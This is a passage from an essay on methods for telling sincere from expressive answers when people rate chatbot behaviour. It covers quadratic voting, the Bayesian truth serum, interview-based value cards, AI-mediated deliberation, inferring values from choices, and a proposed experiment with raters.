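Asking about loyalty first could even make her ratings more partisan, because it reminds her of her party just before she rates and she may then want to be consistent with her answer. And no outlet will satisfy Ruth if she thinks only paying for Daniel's operation would honour his life.

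Extra response options can also change results for reasons unrelated to loyalty. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 language models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in particular dilemmas. The two rankings of values agreed much better when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. For one large model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also give these answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they left few definite choices to rank. People may respond differently, but a researcher who adds an option to only one of two questions should expect the gap between the answers to change even if nobody is answering expressively.

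### Make strong answers expensive

In an ordinary survey, people can agree strongly with every statement. Quadratic voting gives each person a fixed number of credits to spend on votes for or against a list of proposals, so a strong answer on one proposal leaves fewer credits for the others. Casting *n* votes on one proposal uses *n*² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9.

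Suppose Joan has 100 credits to spend on ten principles for chatbots, and she would strongly agree with all ten in an ordinary survey. She could buy three votes for each principle, for 90 credits in total, or spend all 100 on the six she cares about most.

| Principle | Votes | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Report official figures accurately | 6 | 36 |
| Keep conversations private | 5 | 25 |
| Never flatter the government | 5 | 25 |
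| Admit uncertainty | 3 | 9 |
| Be friendly | 2 | 4 |
| Be creative | 1 | 1 |
| Four other principles | 0 | 0 |

A seventh vote for accurate figures would take 13 more credits, so she would have to give up all her votes for admitting uncertainty and for friendliness. She learns something about her own priorities by deciding whether to make that trade.

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested quadratic voting with 3,551 Americans on ten political issues. Some participants got 100 credits to use for votes, some rated their support on an ordinary scale, and others used that scale and also rated each issue's personal importance. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Quadratic votes predicted these donations better than the ordinary scale.

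Four months later, some participants could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, or change how much money they gave another participant after learning which campaigns he had supported. On every measure from this second round, behaviour was at least twice as strongly related to quadratic votes as to answers on the ordinary scale. Adding the question about importance to the ordinary scale strengthened its relationship with behaviour by half at most, but the second round was too small to show that quadratic voting was better than this simpler fix. Quadratic voting also takes more effort, and 6% of the people who used it dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups.

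This is good evidence that quadratic voting identifies people who will act on their opinions, but they may be acting to express who they are. Only 40 of about 4,000 people would win the prize, so promising the whole $100 cost a person $1 on average. An anonymous letter to a Senate committee is unlikely to change the committee's decision. Both let people take a stand while giving up little, and people who enjoy taking a stand in a survey may enjoy doing so in these ways too.

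The credits have the same weakness, because they are worth nothing outside the survey. Spending them on one endorsement only leaves Joan fewer for others, so she may choose the endorsements she most enjoys making. Her five votes against flattering the government could all be expressive. The budget helps if people give expressive answers mostly on issues they care little about, because they will then save their credits for issues they care about more. But if loyalty accounts for the same share of each of Joan's answers, the budget shrinks every answer and leaves that share unchanged.

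Researchers could fix part of this by paying people for credits they don't spend. At 10 cents a credit, Joan's votes against flattery would cost her $2.50. But $2.50 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the votes would partly measure income.

### Pay for honesty without knowing the answer

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards honest answers to questions that have no known correct answer. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her own answer then earns

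score = log(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The full method also scores the predictions for accuracy.

This scoring method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a survey asks whether chatbots should quote official figures even when the figures help the other party. People who want this expect 70% to say yes, and people who don't want it expect 40%. Anna wants it. She thinks the 70% who agree with her will predict 70% and the other 30% will predict 40%, so she expects a geometric average prediction of about 59%. She therefore expects yes to score log(0.70 ÷ 0.59), or +0.17, and, by the same method, no to score −0.21. Someone who doesn't want it expects +0.28 for saying no and −0.22 for saying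 yes. Both expect a higher score for answering truthfully, although they disagree about what most people think.

Weaver and Prelec tested this by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list, a third of which were invented. People paid 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise claimed 42% of the invented ones. This fell to 14% when they could also win $25 for high truth-serum scores. In another experiment that paid people for claiming items, those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented ones, and those with the truth serum claimed 21%. The truth serum also reduced support for the arts donation to 47% in a non-binding vote, close to the 44% in the binding vote.

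In most of these experiments, Weaver and Prelec told people that honesty would pay, and some may have become more honest just because they believed it. But in a version with no explanation, people claimed fewer invented items as they saw what each answer earned, so the payments had some effect of their own. However, Weaver and Prelec cite an earlier experiment in which the method removed only part of the exaggeration in promises to pay. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviewed methods of this kind and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

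A more basic problem for the truth serum is that expressive answers can be honest. If a survey asks Joan which answer she prefers, she can truthfully choose the gloomy one, because she does prefer endorsing it. The survey has to ask about the outcome, for example which answer she would want to read before resigning from her job. Even then, she may decide that giving the expressive answer is worth the money she would lose. Weaver and Prelec paid $1.50 per point in one experiment, and at that rate a lie would cost Anna about 56 cents on average.

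Paying people also does little to correct sincere mistakes. Even with the truth serum, 54% of people claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because it looks like "interjection". Someone who has made a congenial inference also sincerely believes it. Weaver and Prelec doubt that payments would always correct answers that protect a person's flattering self-image, because the person may not realize they are protecting it.

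The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold for political questions. People must start with the same beliefs about the population and update them only on their own opinion. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses a related method to train language models, calls the need for shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use. Supporters of different parties probably don't share them. Each person must also expect the others to be honest, which is hard for someone who thinks the other side always follows its party.

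Small groups are another difficulty because the method compares predictions with the answers people actually give. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the truth serum to groups of 64 responses, cites an example in which it fails with three participants. Standard methods also guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score, which may not be enough for someone who dislikes risk. For yes-or-no questions, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) proposes a method in which honesty gives better odds of reaching any given score, so anyone who wants a higher score should be honest.

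### Ask about cases instead of slogans

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to elicit more than slogans by interviewing people about particular situations. Each of their 500 American participants picked one of three messages to a chatbot. The first came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the second from a parent whose 10-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked the participant what an AI should consider in its reply.

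If the participant answered with a rule or a slogan, the interviewer could ask what good the rule was meant to protect and what she paid attention to when deciding that it was right. It could also ask about a time she had lived by this value, or about someone she admired for it. A participant who answered "pro-choice", for example, might want to help the girl decide for herself without pushing an agenda. The interviewer wrote a card listing what a person who holds the value pays attention to, and the participant could edit it until she was satisfied.

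Participants then read stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. This "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best values for each kind of situation, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if people judged it wiser than other highly ranked values.

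About 97% of participants reached a finished card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder". The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89% felt that it represented them well. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that their cards expressed what they cared about. Participants also approved of values about 38% of the time whether those values were written for their own situation or a different one, so the cards weren't tied to a single case.

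Anna and Peter, who both asked for a truthful AI, would probably get different cards, so a developer would know that they disagreed.

The interview is less good at separating expression from outcomes. Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately leave out criteria that are only a means to an end and keep those that people see as part of living well, looking for choices that people connect with their character or identity. Someone may produce a card about compassion because she wants girls in trouble to get compassionate advice, or because she likes to think of herself as compassionate. In either case, she would say that the card represented her well. The interviewer has replaced a party slogan with something more personal, but people enjoy expressing personal values too.

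The participants also didn't have to face the consequences of the advice. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases. In a harder test, researchers would show a participant the advice that follows from her card in a case where she dislikes the result, and ask whether she still wants the chatbot to give it.

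### Talk it over

People may also think more about outcomes when they discuss a principle with others. A man who has agreed that chatbots should never give medical advice might change his mind after hearing from a carer who had nobody to ask at three in the morning. But a discussion also gives him an audience, and if he wants to show where he stands, he may find it harder to admit that the other side has a point.

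Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the group has to do. Members of a panel that will decide a rule, like those of Brennan and Hamlin's small convention, have some influence over the result. If the panel only exchanges views, its members have an audience but little influence. Graham and Huber found evidence that people enjoy answering surveys mainly for internal reasons, which suggests that the audience may matter less than expected, but their respondents weren't answering in front of other people.

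An AI mediator can keep people from performing for one another. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. Group members write down their opinions separately, and a language model drafts statements the whole group might support. The members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the model revises it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those by human mediators. Nobody has to back down in public, but members also give up nothing by endorsing a statement in their rankings, and a statement that everyone likes may be as vague as "AI should be truthful".

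Reading other people's reasons may provide some of the benefits of discussion without the audience. In Klingefjord and colleagues' study, 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants, but they could say both without having become less expressive. To test whether discussion makes people less expressive, researchers could have them discuss a principle and then choose between two chatbots, some in private and others in front of the group. If discussion reduces expression, the private choices should move towards those people make when they have to use the chatbot themselves. If people are more expressive in front of an audience, the public choices should be more partisan than the private ones, although group pressure could have the same effect.

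### Learn from choices

Someone who can't put her values into words could let an AI infer them from her choices. Ellis and Huang compared this approach with written instructions in a study of 267 Americans. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for her. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted 13 new choices using either her earlier choices or her instructions. Its predictions were right 74% of the time with the choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no information about her. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, as long as neither was between lotteries where one was obviously better.

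People had good reason to write useful instructions, because the AI's choices could determine their bonus, but they apparently found it difficult. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a person's choices, its predictions were right 73% of the time. People also weren't good at telling which approach worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose to rely on the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

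Lotteries of this kind are private and give people little to express, so the experiment shows that choices can be a slightly better guide than statements even when people aren't answering expressively. If a study of political values found the same three-point gap, the gap would be poor evidence that people were answering expressively. Ellis and Huang leave it to future research to study situations in which people want to look good.

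Their payment method would also give Joan too weak an incentive. Each choice a person made for herself in the second round had a 1 in 52 chance of determining her bonus. That may be enough when people have no other reason to prefer one lottery, but at those odds Joan would pick the gloomy answer 69% of the time, as she does in her ordinary work.

If a person's statements and choices conflict, the result may depend on which AI she uses. Ellis and Huang gave AI models both a person's instructions and her earlier choices, in cases where the two favored different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49%. Someone who writes expressive instructions but chooses based on outcomes could therefore get the outcome she prefers more often from one model than from another.

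### A study of raters

Raising the stakes and providing an outlet could work well together. Higher stakes give people a reason to choose the outcome they want, and an outlet gives them another way to express themselves, so they have less reason to do it through their choice. The proposed study below would use both on ratings of chatbot answers, and its numbers are illustrative.

The researchers recruit supporters of both main parties, and each person compares four pairs of answers. Two pairs are about the economy. In each, one answer gives the official figures, and the other is vague but suits the rater's party. One vague answer is gloomy and the other is cheerful, so that the researchers don't mistake a preference for gloomy answers for party loyalty. The other two pairs are not political, and one answer in each is plainly worse, such as a recipe that leaves out the oven temperature. These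 pairs measure carelessness, like the option in Shayo and Harel's experiment that nobody had a good reason to choose.

A coin toss decides whether a person rates at low or high stakes. At low stakes, the researchers tell her they will delete the ratings and never train a chatbot on them, which removes any strategic reason for a partisan pick. At high stakes, the researchers draw one of the four pairs, and the rater gets a chatbot that answers the way she picked. She has to rely on it for a task on the same subject, such as forecasting next month's unemployment rate, and can earn up to $20 for accuracy.

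Half of each group start by saying what they think of the government's record, on a scale and in their own words. The other half do this at the end, without being told in advance. Everyone has to spend at least a minute on each pair and summarise both answers before choosing, so that people facing high stakes don't read more carefully than the rest. Finally, the researchers ask people what they thought would happen to their ratings, because the stakes can only affect those who believed they were real.

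The likely explanations for partisan picks predict different results.

| Explanation | When stakes rise | With the outlet first, at low stakes | In the non-political pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Fewer partisan picks | Fewer partisan picks | No change |
| A settled belief that the partisan answer is right | No change | No change | No change |
| Biased reasoning on the spot | Fewer partisan picks | Little change | No change |
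| Carelessness | Fewer partisan picks | No change | Fewer bad picks at high stakes |

The best evidence of expression would be a fall in partisan picks both when the stakes rise and when people have the outlet first, with no change in the non-political pairs. If partisan picks fell only when the stakes rose, the cause could be expression or biased reasoning. If they rose when people had the outlet first, the question about the government had probably reminded people of their loyalties. If neither change made a difference and people had believed in the stakes, most of the partisan picks were probably sincere. A few people might still enjoy cheering for their side enough to give up the money, which the researchers could check by raising the prize.

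Testing the outlet would take many more raters than testing the stakes. Suppose one rater in five is like Joan, and the rest pick the vague answer 10% of the time in every condition. If the researchers will delete the ratings, Joan's *s* is 0 and she picks the vague answer 73% of the time. If her pick has a 1 in 4 chance of counting, she does so 18% of the time. Across all raters, vague picks fall from about 23% to 12%, and the researchers would need about 180 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When the ratings will be deleted, an outlet that halved *e* would lower vague picks only from about 23% to 20%, and detecting that would take more than 5,000 people in each group. These figures assume one rating per person. Collecting several from each person would somewhat reduce the number of people needed, but each extra question also makes any one pick less likely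 to count.

The study would have to change for questions about values, where the researchers can't pay for accuracy. They could use one-sided and balanced answers about school vouchers, like those Stray and colleagues showed their raters. At high stakes, a rater's pick would decide which answer someone actually gets. Some raters would pick for themselves, for the next month. Others would pick for a stranger who is about to vote on vouchers and would see both answers before voting.

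If raters chose one-sided answers when the researchers were going to delete the ratings, but balanced ones for themselves and for strangers, many of the one-sided picks were probably expressive. If they chose balanced answers for themselves and one-sided answers for strangers, they probably wanted to persuade people, which is a preference about an outcome. If they chose one-sided answers in all three situations, and kept choosing them when their picks were certain to count, a developer would have good reason to believe they wanted the chatbot they had endorsed.
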